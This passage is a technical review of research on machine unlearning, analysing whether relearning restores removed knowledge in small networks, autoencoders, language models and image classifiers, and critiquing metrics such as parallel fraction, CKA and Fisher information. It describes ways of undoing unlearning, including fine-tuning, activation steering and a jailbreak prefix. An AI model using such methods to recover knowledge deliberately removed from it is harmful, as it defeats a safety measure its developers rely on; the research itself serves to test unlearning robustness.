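Fine-tuning on the other clauses works like a held-out relearning test because the data contain no examples that satisfy the target clause. The clause still came back in 46% of the networks after gradient ascent and in 83% after the task vector method. (The median of 37 epochs must describe only the networks that recovered, since more than half did not.) The distilled students had never been trained on the target clause, so they are a rough control, and none of them learned it this way. This is good evidence that gradient ascent and the task vector method left information about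 the clause in the weights.

Networks recovered more easily through training on the other clauses when the formula's clauses shared variables. The failure rate fell to 17% after gradient ascent and to zero after the task vector method, but it was still 94% for the students. This fits Kodama and colleagues' view that training on one clause can restore weights that another clause also uses.

But the 80% criterion counts only correct detections, so a network that outputs "true" for every input would score 100%. Kodama and colleagues also describe measuring false alarms on inputs that satisfy no clause, but they leave these out of their recovery tables. The omission matters most for the first two columns of results, because they describe the target data as samples that satisfy the target clause. If every sample has the label "true", raising the output for all inputs would be enough to pass. Recovery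 on the full dataset is more convincing because that dataset also contains inputs for which "true" is wrong.

The small distances also need careful interpretation, because cosine distance ignores length and the weights of a clause in a positive neuron are nearly equal. Suppose the weights are (2, 2, 2, 2) and unlearning lowers each by 0.5. The result, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), points in the same direction, so the distance is 0 even though the network has lost a quarter of the signal. The same change to the mixed weights (−1, −1, −1, 2) gives a distance of about 0.06. As this example would lead us to expect, the distances in the table after gradient ascent and the task vector method are larger for negative neurons. Kodama and colleagues' heat maps show weights very close to the original ones, so their conclusion that unlearning was shallow is probably right, but the heat maps are better evidence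 for it than a distance of 0.000.

### Whether the movement was a reversal

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways that training on other clauses could bring back the target clause. Unlearning might be so shallow that almost any small disturbance undoes it. Alternatively, the clauses might share features, so that improving the others pulls the weights back towards their old values. They call this second possibility directed reversal.

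To decide between these, they computed the parallel fraction, the share of the fine-tuning movement that lies along the line of the unlearning displacement. They computed it separately for each neuron and each clause, using only the weights from that clause's variables, and averaged the results over 13 settings with four to eight variables per clause.

After task vector unlearning, the average for the target clause was between 0.97 and 1.00, whichever data Kodama and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Chance would give at most about 0.42, so random drift is a poor explanation. They conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding.

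The control clauses, which the networks had not unlearned, weaken this conclusion. Their parallel fractions were almost as high (0.91 to 1.00), and their weights moved almost as far (0.11 to 0.18, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the target clause). The task vector may have displaced the whole network, and fine-tuning may have moved all of it back. That would still be a reversal, but the high fraction would have no special connection to the return of the target clause.

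High fractions could also have a much less interesting cause. The gradient for the weight from variable i to a hidden neuron is an average, over the inputs that activate the neuron, of

(output error) × (the neuron's output weight) × xᵢ.

Only xᵢ depends on the variable. When an input satisfies a clause, all the clause's variables equal 1, so their weights receive the same update. On other inputs, the variables equal 1 about equally often, so their weights receive roughly the same update on average. Unlearning and fine-tuning would then each shift all of a clause's weights by nearly the same amount, so any two such shifts would lie along nearly the same line.

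For example, suppose unlearning lowers four weights by 0.50, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.50, and fine-tuning raises them by 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10. The parallel fraction is 0.995. But if one subtracts the average change from each list, no reversal remains, because the weight that fell most rose least.

Gradient ascent results in the appendix help test this objection. When clauses share variables, those variables no longer play identical roles, so the shifts should be less equal. After fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, the parallel fraction for control clauses was indeed lower with shared variables, at 0.77 instead of 0.96 in negative neurons and 0.83 instead of 0.99 in positive ones. For the target clause, though, it remained at 0.98 in both kinds of neuron, which directed reversal explains more easily than equal shifts do. But gradient ascent may have barely moved the control weights, which would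 make the direction of their displacement mostly noise and could explain part of the gap. Kodama and colleagues don't report how long the displacements were, so this is hard to judge.

Negative neurons also give some support to the idea that relearning reverses unlearning. Whether such a neuron is active depends on which of the clause's variables are true, so its gradients should differ more between variables than a positive neuron's do. Yet the target clause's parallel fraction in negative neurons was at least 0.98 for every method and dataset decomposed.

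But a fraction near 1 doesn't guarantee recovery. In formulas without shared variables, it averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for the target clause after gradient ascent and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. Under the same conditions, 54% of the networks never reached the 80% mark. Unless Kodama and colleagues excluded these failures from the average, which they don't mention doing, many networks moved along the old line without recovering the clause.

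A high fraction is almost inevitable when fine-tuning uses the target clause itself. The task vector method defines its displacement by training on that clause, so training on it again should move the weights along nearly the same line. The useful cases are therefore those with unrelated data. For these, a signed fraction, computed after subtracting the average shift of each clause's weights, would be a much stronger test than the published fraction. Of the two explanations that Kodama and colleagues compare, directed reversal fits the present evidence better, but they haven't shown that the reversal is specific to the clause that returned.

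### The distilled students

Of these networks, a student that starts from random weights is the most likely to relearn the clause with a new encoding, but Kodama and colleagues did not decompose its recovery. They report parallel fractions for the task vector method in the main text and for gradient ascent in the appendix, but not for distillation. The distances of about 1 don't show whether the student used a new encoding, because they compare the original network with the student before relearning.

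Those distances are also weaker evidence of a different encoding than they seem. Reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its output unchanged, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) sets out formally, so a student might have the original's codes on different neurons. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore matches neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing networks. Kodama and colleagues describe no such step. Without this matching, two networks trained on the full formula from different random weights would probably also be about 1 apart.

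The students' failure to relearn from the full dataset is puzzling, since that dataset included the target clause. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding has no easy place for another clause. Lack of space seems unlikely to be the reason, because errors in Adler and colleagues' networks began only when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons, and the formulas here have at most eight clauses. A simpler possibility is that 60 epochs were too few. With four equally common clauses, at most a quarter of the full dataset satisfies the target, so a student that needs 17 epochs on target data alone might need 68 or more. Or perhaps the students trained only on target data had just learned to output "true" more often, which the full dataset would discourage. False alarm rates would help to settle this.

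Distillation has a similar effect in language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to imitate the English-only model until their outputs almost matched its own. When fine-tuned on Korean, the first student relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The fast relearning evidently depended mostly on what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

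So a distilled student that relearns a clause, or Korean, is mostly learning it from the new data, and may well encode it differently from the original network. But a different encoding in the student wouldn't show that an ordinary unlearned model, whose weights still contain the information, builds a new circuit to reach it.

A different encoding after removal can be the correct result. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, built a network small enough to analyse exactly. In their setup, removing very little data changes what the network ought to learn. Every input includes a shortcut, a number proportional to the correct label. It also includes a pair of numbers whose product has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set.

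If the forget set is a fraction ε of the data, the pair is scaled by √ε in the retain set and √(1 − ε) in the forget set. Their product therefore has size ε in the retain set, which is a fraction 1 − ε of the data, and size 1 − ε with the wrong sign in the forget set. The two contributions cancel however small ε is, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the product is predictive. A retrained network learns to use it, and with enough training the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. The ideal unlearned model would then rely on a feature that the original model never had. Successful unlearning can therefore require a large change from the original encoding, and only a comparison with a retrained model can show whether it does.

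### Restoring a single bias

Samanta and colleagues studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x has 16 numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is present with 10% probability, in which case its number lies between 0.2 and 1. Otherwise, the number is zero. An encoder compresses the input into four numbers, h = Ex, and a decoder computes the reconstruction ReLU(Uh + b). The 16 features overlap because they share four dimensions. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions in h.

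Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and continued to train the decoder on reconstruction, but penalised any output for B. They measured the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for a random input that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means that B's output tends to be higher for inputs that don't contain B.

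After suppression, the average AUROC across 100 networks was 0.505. Samanta and colleagues then changed one number, setting B's bias back to its earlier value, and the average rose to 0.815. To see why, take an input that contains only B, with magnitude m. The value that enters the ReLU is

z = q·m + b_B,

where q measures how strongly B raises its own output and b_B is the bias. In all 100 networks q was still positive after suppression. B still raised z, but the bias was so low that z usually stayed negative and the ReLU replaced it with zero. Raising the bias brings the values above zero again, in the same order as before.

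The recovery was only partial. With a threshold chosen to give about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In a separate group of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored. Restoring B's decoder weights as well brought back the original output exactly. This was inevitable because the encoder never changed, and Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that keeping it fixed guaranteed the survival of the representation. It also kept h the same throughout, so measuring only the activations in h would have shown no displacement after unlearning and no return after the repair.

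#### Inputs without the feature

A second repair shows that a higher output can easily be mistaken for recovery. Instead of restoring the bias, Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU(z) with the absolute value |z|, which turns negative values into positive outputs rather than zeros. This appeared to work on inputs that contained B, where the mean squared error in B's output fell from 0.397 to 0.229, close to the 0.223 they obtained by restoring the bias.

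Inputs without B gave the opposite result, with an error of 0.912 using the absolute value and 0.0014 using the restored bias. A example with q = 1 and b_B = −1.2 shows why the absolute value failed. An input with only B at magnitude 0.5 gives z = −0.7. Because A points the opposite way, an input with only A at the same magnitude gives z = −1.7. The absolute values are 0.7 and 1.7, so B's output is higher when only A is present. Even an empty input gives 1.2, which is higher than the output for B alone. In all 100 networks, AUROC for telling B alone from A alone was exactly zero, and on mixed inputs it averaged 0.159.

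The two repairs would have scored equally well on an evaluation that used only inputs containing B. Kodama and colleagues' 80% criterion has this weakness, as does any relearning test that measures only whether an unlearned model gives the forgotten answer again, and not how often it gives that answer to questions where the answer is wrong. For the WHO question, a better test would also check whether the relearned model gives 1948 as the founding year of other organisations.

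#### When the encoder can change

Restoring the bias depended on keeping the encoder fixed during suppression. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The length of B's contribution to h had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023, so there was almost no signal left for the bias to expose. When the encoder trained at a tenth of the decoder's rate, the length still fell to 0.013.

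Training on the other 15 outputs caused this, not the penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues started from suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained on different parts of the loss. Training only the other 15 outputs reduced the length of B's contribution to 0.0025, while training only B's output left it at 0.176. The length didn't change when they trained the other outputs with B always set to zero in the input.

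B was statistically independent of the other features, so it could only disturb their reconstruction. Let v be the vector that B adds to h, σ² the variance of B and n the number of outputs. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the disturbance raises the reconstruction error by

(σ²/n) · vᵀHv,

where the matrix H records how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in h. Gradient descent shrinks v in the directions that affect those outputs and leaves it alone in any that don't.

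Most unlearning methods for language models include a similar term to preserve performance on the retain set. In this network, that term weakened the target's representation more than the penalty on the target did. However, facts in a language model are rarely independent of everything else, and the term would tend to preserve a fact that helps with retained text.

The weakened signal was still partly detectable. A linear classifier could barely detect B from h, with an AUROC of 0.511, but a more flexible decision-tree classifier reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced the decision-tree classifier's AUROC to 0.502. Samanta and colleagues restored saved parameters by hand and did not fine-tune these networks to relearn B. Fine-tuning might amplify the remaining signal along its old direction or give B a new direction, and a good AUROC afterwards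 would be compatible with both.

### From small networks to language models

The bias repair works less well in slightly more realistic networks. With a second hidden layer that could change during suppression, the repair raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a version that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in language models, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. The output still ranked the inputs correctly, so the bias had no hidden ranking to expose. In networks that learned their own encoder, with no imposed overlap between A and B, the repair raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658.

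Samanta and colleagues also tested a transformer with two blocks and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Raising the bias of a suppressed token increased its probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They point out that raising a token's bias always increases its probability, whatever the input, so the increase is not evidence of selective recovery. They do not claim that unlearning in large language models follows the same dynamics, and Kodama and colleagues leave that question to future work.

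These experiments can't establish how often relearning in a language model reverses the unlearning. Their networks have at most a few layers, and the features are known in advance and mostly independent. A fact in a language model may depend on many layers and share its weights with thousands of other facts. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests twelve unlearning methods on larger networks by restoring the original model's features in unlearned image classifiers. It has to extract those features with another trained network instead of reading them from the weights.

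Small networks can establish that something is possible or that a measurement can fail. In these networks, an output can disappear while its representation stays intact, and training on other material can restore a lost clause. A parallel fraction can also be near 1 for clauses that the network never lost. The same could happen with a language model's activations if fine-tuning on almost any text moves them along a few common directions.

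## Activations before unlearning, after it and after relearning

In large language models, researchers compare activations before unlearning, after it and after relearning instead of examining the weights. In one of the most extensive comparisons, by Xu and colleagues, the activations recover along with accuracy on the forget set in many runs. In others, the model regains much of its accuracy while its activations stay far from the original ones.

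### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues mainly trained Yi-6B to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems. They used gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training on random labels, plus versions of gradient ascent and NPO that penalise departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set. In *single unlearning*, the model receives one request to remove a batch of data. In *continual unlearning*, the same model receives up to 100 requests in sequence.

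For relearning, they briefly fine-tuned the unlearned model on about as much text as the forget set contained. They then classified the outcomes by two differences in accuracy, computed separately for the forget set and the retain set:

Δᵤ = original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy

Δᵣ = original model's accuracy − relearned model's accuracy

Forgetting is *catastrophic* if Δᵤ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and *non-catastrophic* if Δᵤ is close to zero on the retain set. It is *reversible* if Δᵣ is close to zero on the forget set, and *irreversible* if Δᵣ stays large there.

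| Regime | Retain-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning | Example on Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Collapses | Recovers | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Almost unchanged | Recovers | NPO, one request |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Collapses | Stays low | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
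| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Almost unchanged | Stays low | No clear case |

These labels describe only accuracy. A model that recovered its accuracy through an entirely new circuit would still be labeled reversible, so the label is not evidence that the activations returned to what they were before unlearning.

The regime also depends on the model and the task. Yi-6B recovered from gradient ascent after 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the same settings, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, before and after relearning. After only six unlearning requests, relearning raised its score from 0% to 77.8%, compared with 80.1% originally.

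### Lower accuracy with almost unchanged activations

Unlearning can change a model's behaviour while leaving its activations very similar. Gradient ascent on a single unlearning request lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. CKA between the original and unlearned models still stayed close to 1 in every layer, as did PCA similarity, apart from small dips in the shallow and final layers.

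One reason is that accuracy counts only the model's top choice. Suppose the model gives the right word a score of 5.0 and the closest alternative 4.8. Lowering the first score by 0.3 changes the answer, although the activations may hardly differ. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument with a first-order approximation:

log p(y|x; θ + δ) ≈ log p(y|x; θ) + ∇log p(y|x; θ) · δ,

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the change that unlearning makes to them. The probability changes most when δ lies along the gradient. Gradient ascent moves the weights along exactly this line, so a small update can do a lot of damage to the output.

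CKA's insensitivity to small changes may also contribute. But the PCA shift was small too, so the activations probably did stay close to the original ones. That makes these runs a poor test of reversal, because the activations moved so little that it would be hard to distinguish a return from noise.

The similarity scores also showed little sign of general damage. Xu and colleagues describe the loss on the retain set after single unlearning as only 2 to 5 points, but their results for gradient ascent show losses of 11.5 to 16.0 points, not much smaller than those on the forget set.

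### A hundred requests

Continual unlearning displaced the activations much further. The table shows runs on the arXiv and GitHub data, including some with RMU and two newer methods, UnDIAL and PDU. UnDIAL trains the model to imitate its own outputs with the target tokens' scores lowered. PDU evens out the model's token scores on the forget set, under a constraint that protects the retain set. The distances are mean PCA distances on forget-set text, and the last column divides the distance after relearning by the distance before it.

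| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy before and after relearning | Distance before and after relearning | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 9.6 → 2.1 | 22% |
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% → 2.1% | 133.2 → 104.6 | 79% |
| RMU | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.1% → 78.5% | 10.7 → 0.9 | 8% |
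| RMU | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3% → 45.5% | 40.3 → 33.4 | 83% |
| UnDIAL | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9% → 61.3% | 24.7 → 8.8 | 36% |
| PDU | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% → 41.2% | 45.7 → 36.3 | 79% |

RMU and PDU at the highest learning rate both regained more than 40% accuracy, even though about four fifths of the activation distance remained. In the gradient ascent runs, accuracy seemed to recover only when the activations returned. With a similar share of the distance remaining after gradient ascent, accuracy was 2.1%.

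The absolute distances don't explain the difference either. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ produced an unlearned model at a distance of 31.7 from the original, with 0% accuracy. The relearned PDU model was further from the original, at 36.3, but its accuracy was 41.2%. It may partly rely on new computation, or its remaining displacement may lie in directions that later layers don't use. The mean PCA distance covers only two directions per layer, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

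Llama-3-8B-Instruct also recovered much more of its accuracy than of its original activations. After NPO at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 20.6% to 43.6%, while the activation distance fell only from 1.26 to 1.03. Because these distances are small, variation between runs might account for much of the change in them.

#### Whether aggressive unlearning is irreversible

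Gradient ascent at the highest learning rate broke the whole model. It scored 19.3% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five answers gives 20%, and 0% on GSM8K. Relearning restored neither accuracy nor activations, so this run can't help us decide whether relearning reverses unlearning or builds a new circuit.

Xu and colleagues explain such collapses by splitting unlearning's effect on the output into contributions from single changed layers, pairs of changed layers, and so on. A network with 32 layers has 32 single-layer terms and 496 pairs. If each layer's change is 1% of the size of its weights, the single-layer terms add up to at most about 32% of the output and the pairs to about 5%. At 10% per layer, these limits rise to 320% and 496%, so interactions between layers can outweigh the layers' separate effects. This helps to explain why aggressive unlearning displaces activations so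 far, but not why later training couldn't bring them back.

The relearning procedure may partly explain why some models did not recover. The results list the same learning rate for unlearning and relearning, and a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems to have been harmful in both. After six requests of gradient difference at this rate, Yi-6B still had a forget-set accuracy of 77.0%. Relearning lowered it to 61.6% and cut the GSM8K score from 37.8% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning that does this much damage to a working model may also fail to restore one that unlearning has damaged. Relearning every model at the same low rate would be a fairer test of irreversibility.

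One behavioural score, the AUROC of membership inference, did recover in the broken gradient ascent model. Membership inference uses a model's output probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The AUROC fell from 70.8% to 26.1% after unlearning, then rose to 74.5% after relearning, although the model still predicted almost nothing correctly. The score depends only on whether forget-set text gets higher probabilities than retain-set text, so relearning on the forget set can recreate this gap without restoring the model.

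### Separating return from new learning

Relearned models sometimes outperform the original. After Yi-6B was unlearned using NPO with the retain-set penalty and then relearned, its forget-set accuracy reached 83.8%, the highest for that model, compared with 78.9% originally. A return to the old state can't fully explain this improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and relearning together reorganise the representations in a useful way.

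A simpler explanation is that most of the gain from relearning probably came from ordinary training on the forget set, which was also the test set. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, this method had lowered accuracy only to 77.6%, so at most 1.3 of the 6.2 points gained were a recovery of lost accuracy. Fine-tuning the original model on the same data would show whether it also reaches about 84%. After gradient ascent, the relearned model was only one or two points better than the original, which is close to the variation between random seeds.

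Other abilities are less likely to have come from the relearning data. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ reduced Yi-6B's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 0%, and relearning on arXiv abstracts and code restored it to 39.9%. CommonsenseQA fell from 73.1% to 19.6% and recovered to 70.2%. The model is unlikely to have regained grade-school mathematics and common sense at almost exactly the old level by learning them from abstracts and code. More plausibly, gradient ascent disabled something that many abilities depend on, and relearning repaired it.

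Xu and colleagues also varied the relearning data, starting from a Yi-6B model that had 0% accuracy and a distance of 31.7 after 100 requests of gradient ascent at 6 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives forget-set accuracy, then distance, for different amounts of relearning text as a share of the forget set's size.

| Relearning data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3%, 8.5 | 75.8%, 6.4 | 77.1%, 4.3 | 79.2%, 2.2 |
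| Retain set | 0.05%, 30.6 | 11.2%, 25.5 | 45.2%, 14.7 | 75.9%, 7.5 |
| Unrelated text | 0.02%, 31.0 | 6.5%, 27.7 | 38.8%, 17.5 | 65.7%, 9.1 |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3%. Even if the model predicted that tenth perfectly, it scored at least about 64% on the other nine tenths. Training on enough unrelated text, which contains none of the forget set, brought accuracy to 65.7%.

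Models relearned on different data also had similar accuracies at similar distances. For example, relearning on all of the retain-set text gave 75.9% accuracy at a distance of 7.5, and relearning on 30% of the forget set gave 75.8% at 6.4. This would make sense if relearning on each kind of text repaired much the same damage. But distance alone doesn't determine accuracy. The unlearned model in the first row of the earlier table had an accuracy of 16.8% at an average distance of 9.6, while the model relearned on unrelated text reached 65.7% at 9.1.

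It's unclear how much of this recovery involves the forgotten material. A model that had never read a particular abstract would still predict many of its words, because scientific English is fairly predictable. The 65.7% might therefore reflect only recovered general ability, with no memory of specific abstracts. Deeb and Roger's independent facts avoid this problem, because general ability doesn't help a model predict an invented birthday.

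The retain-set activations also suggest a general repair. After gradient ascent at 5 × 10⁻⁶, relearning on the forget set reduced the distance on retain-set text from 8.8 to 1.05, the same proportion as on forget-set text. So the return was not specific to the forgotten material, nor was it just an effect of measuring activations on the text used for fine-tuning. Similarly, control clauses in Kodama and colleagues' networks moved back along with the target clause.

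Xu and colleagues tried four ways to restore the model's accuracy without fine-tuning: paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix, five examples from the forget set in the prompt, and rounding the weights to four bits. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03%, and the distance stayed between 29 and 32. Fine-tuning the same model raised accuracy to 78.2% and reduced the distance to 1.0.

### Fisher information

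Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the predictions depend on each weight, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight wᵢ, this is

Fᵢᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²

over the test inputs. A large value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the probability of the text. They plotted a histogram of these values for each layer.

Aggressive gradient ascent shifted the histogram peaks in the middle and deep layers to values several orders of magnitude smaller, and they stayed there after relearning. After moderate unlearning, relearning returned the histograms to roughly their original positions.

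But a restored histogram of Fisher values is weak evidence that the old computation has returned. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 9 and 1 in the original model, and 1 and 9 in the relearned model. The histograms are identical, although the relearned model depends mainly on a different weight. Comparing the values weight by weight would reveal the change.

Fisher information also depends on how well the model fits the text. As the probability the model assigns to the correct text approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero. Extra training on the forget set can therefore lower Fisher information even if the model still relies on the same weights.

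### Updating selected weights

In the main experiments, no run was both irreversible and non-catastrophic. Xu and colleagues came closest with WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the weights it scores as most influential. They combined it with gradient difference and made 50 unlearning requests on Yi-6B. They then relearned on half of the retain set or on unrelated text, but not on the forget set.

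Relearning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9% and reduced the distance from 11.8 to 9.0. In a second model, unlearned at a higher learning rate, relearning on unrelated text raised accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5% and reduced the distance from 26.0 to 24.6. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B also recovered only a few points after relearning on unrelated text.

Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to include "seemingly". WAGLE is not clearly more durable than gradient ascent when relearning uses a comparable amount of data. The WAGLE models were retrained on either half of the retain set, which is 25 requests' worth of text, or 50 requests' worth of unrelated text. In the gradient ascent experiment, 30 requests' worth of retain-set text brought accuracy to only 11.2%, and 60 requests' worth of unrelated text brought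 it to 38.8%. The forget set worked much faster in that experiment, so a convincing demonstration of irreversibility would have to include relearning on part of the forget set. The two WAGLE models had also lost 9.6 and 14.1 points on the retain set, which is not close to zero.

### Early and late layers in a multilingual model

A distance averaged over all layers can't show which layers unlearning changes. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) examined each layer separately. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its author biographies, and then made the models unlearn two of the authors (1%). Their main method was direct preference optimization, which trained the models to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer.

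Unlearning in one language could affect another even when the model answered poorly in the first. One Qwen model, fine-tuned in Turkish, scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the languages share a representation in the earlier layers, and that the later layers turn this representation into words of a particular language.

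Xiang and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models by the cosine similarity of their activations at the last token of each question. The activations remained closely aligned in the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones. Some late divergence was inevitable because the model predicts the first word of its answer at this position, so a change from the true answer to "I don't know" has to appear by the end of the network. The agreement in the earlier layers is more informative, but even unrelated questions have high cosine similarities in these models, so the researchers rely on differences between layers and models instead of absolute values.

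This result and the PCA plots can both be correct, even though the plots show the original and unlearned models in separate clusters for Chinese questions as early as layer 10. If unlearning adds the same small vector to the activations for every question, and the activations otherwise vary little between questions, PCA may separate the clusters completely while each cosine similarity stays near 1.

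Xiang and colleagues also compared the unlearned model with the base model, which had never seen any of the fictitious authors. The two models formed separate clusters from the earliest layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that unlearning did not fully remove the knowledge. But the base model is the wrong reference for that conclusion, because a perfectly unlearned model should still know the other 198 authors, which the base model does not. A better reference would be the base model fine-tuned on those 198 authors alone.

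#### Recovery without fine-tuning

Their recovery experiment did not use relearning. They changed the activations while the unlearned model was running, a technique called *steering*:

1. Take the original model and make a copy of it unlearn a different group of authors from the retain set.
2. For each layer, compute the average difference between the copy's activations and the original model's on questions about that group.
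3. Scale this difference and subtract it from the activations of the unlearned model under test, in a few consecutive layers.

This intervention recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, although the vectors came from other authors. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. The recovery figures are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues chose the intervention's strength and the number of layers using the forget set itself.

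Steering worked here, while changing the prompt failed in Xu and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because the damage was so different. The model here had unlearned two people and otherwise worked normally, whereas gradient ascent on 100 unlearning requests had broken Yi-6B. The steering result shows that a shift in activations common to many facts contributes to the suppression. Relearning could recover the facts by reversing this shift, but the success of steering doesn't show that fine-tuning does so.

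### Changing the reference model

Comparing the relearned model with the original shows how much of the change relearning has undone, but not whether unlearning produced the right change to begin with. To test that, Yong and colleagues compared image classifiers that had unlearned one class with retrained models. They tested seven unlearning methods on a small network, ResNet-18, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

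Comparing an unlearned model with the original and with retrained networks can lead to very different conclusions. After SCRUB, an unlearning method that trains a model to disagree with the original on the forget set, the network recognised 0% of the pictures in the forgotten class and still classified 99% of the others correctly. On the forgotten class, however, its average CKA with retrained networks was 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the original network. SCRUB had clearly changed the network, but by this measure the change made it less similar to the retrained networks. If relearning then restored the original activations, it would undo a change that had not achieved the right result.

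Networks retrained without the forget set also provide a baseline for how much a classifier can recover when it has no trace of that set. Yong and colleagues froze each network's internal layers and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes. The new layer recognised 98.2% of pictures from the forget class in the original network and 45.1% in a retrained one. Features learned from the other nine classes evidently help to recognise the tenth, so 45% accuracy after unlearning would not be evidence that information had survived. Accuracy after POUR-P was 83.4%, which is much stronger evidence of survival, although that network's own output layer recognised none of these pictures.

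For relearning, they fine-tuned the networks on five pictures from the missing class until the networks recognised at least 90% of its test pictures. The table gives the time this took and the accuracy on the other classes at that point.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
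| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Networks unlearned with SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, or POUR-D, which retrains the internal representation, relearned the class faster than retrained networks and kept more of their other abilities. This suggests that they still contained information about the class. SCRUB's much faster recovery is weak evidence of retained information, because a network that labels every picture with the missing class would produce the same result.

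The linear test did not reliably predict relearning. After unlearning with Amnesiac, a method that trains on wrong labels, the test correctly classified 74.7% of examples from the missing class, yet none of these networks relearned the class in the time allowed. Information that a new output layer can extract may still be hard to use with a particular fine-tuning procedure.

This relearning experiment measured speed and accuracy, but not whether activations returned to their state before unlearning. Because it includes retrained networks, recording every network's activations would make it possible to test whether relearning reverses unlearning.

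### Whether the returned activations produce the answers

Even with the right reference, comparing activations before and after relearning can't establish that the behaviour recovers because the activations return to their original state. Suppose unlearning adds a vector v, which later layers ignore, to the middle-layer activations, and also lowers the correct word's score at the output. Relearning has to undo the change at the output to bring the answer back. If the same weight updates also happen to remove v, the middle-layer activations will move back toward their original values as accuracy recovers, even though v never affected the answer.

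Something like this could have happened in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Gradient ascent displaced activations on all kinds of text, and fine-tuning on all kinds of text moved them back. Distance and accuracy were closely related during relearning, as we would expect if the returned activations supported the answers. But a general repair of the model could also have reduced the distance and raised accuracy, while a smaller change that the measure doesn't detect restored the specific facts.

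The relationship between activations and recovery can also depend on the recovery method. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared activations for questions that named a concept with activations for anonymised versions of the same questions, and measured how widely the directions of these differences were scattered. After unlearning, models with more scattered directions were harder to restore by putting examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). The sign of the correlation between scatter and difficulty of recovery varied across the four recovery methods they tested, none of which was relearning.

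Xiang and colleagues explicitly avoid strong causal claims from their cosine similarities, which measure only whether two activations point in similar directions. Their steering experiment is stronger evidence because they changed the activations and measured the effect on the answers. A similar test of relearning would replace the returned activations in the relearned model with the unlearned model's activations for the same input. If the model then stops answering correctly, it probably depends on the returned activations, unless the replacement disrupted the model more generally. If it still answers correctly, it doesn't need the returned activations to do so.

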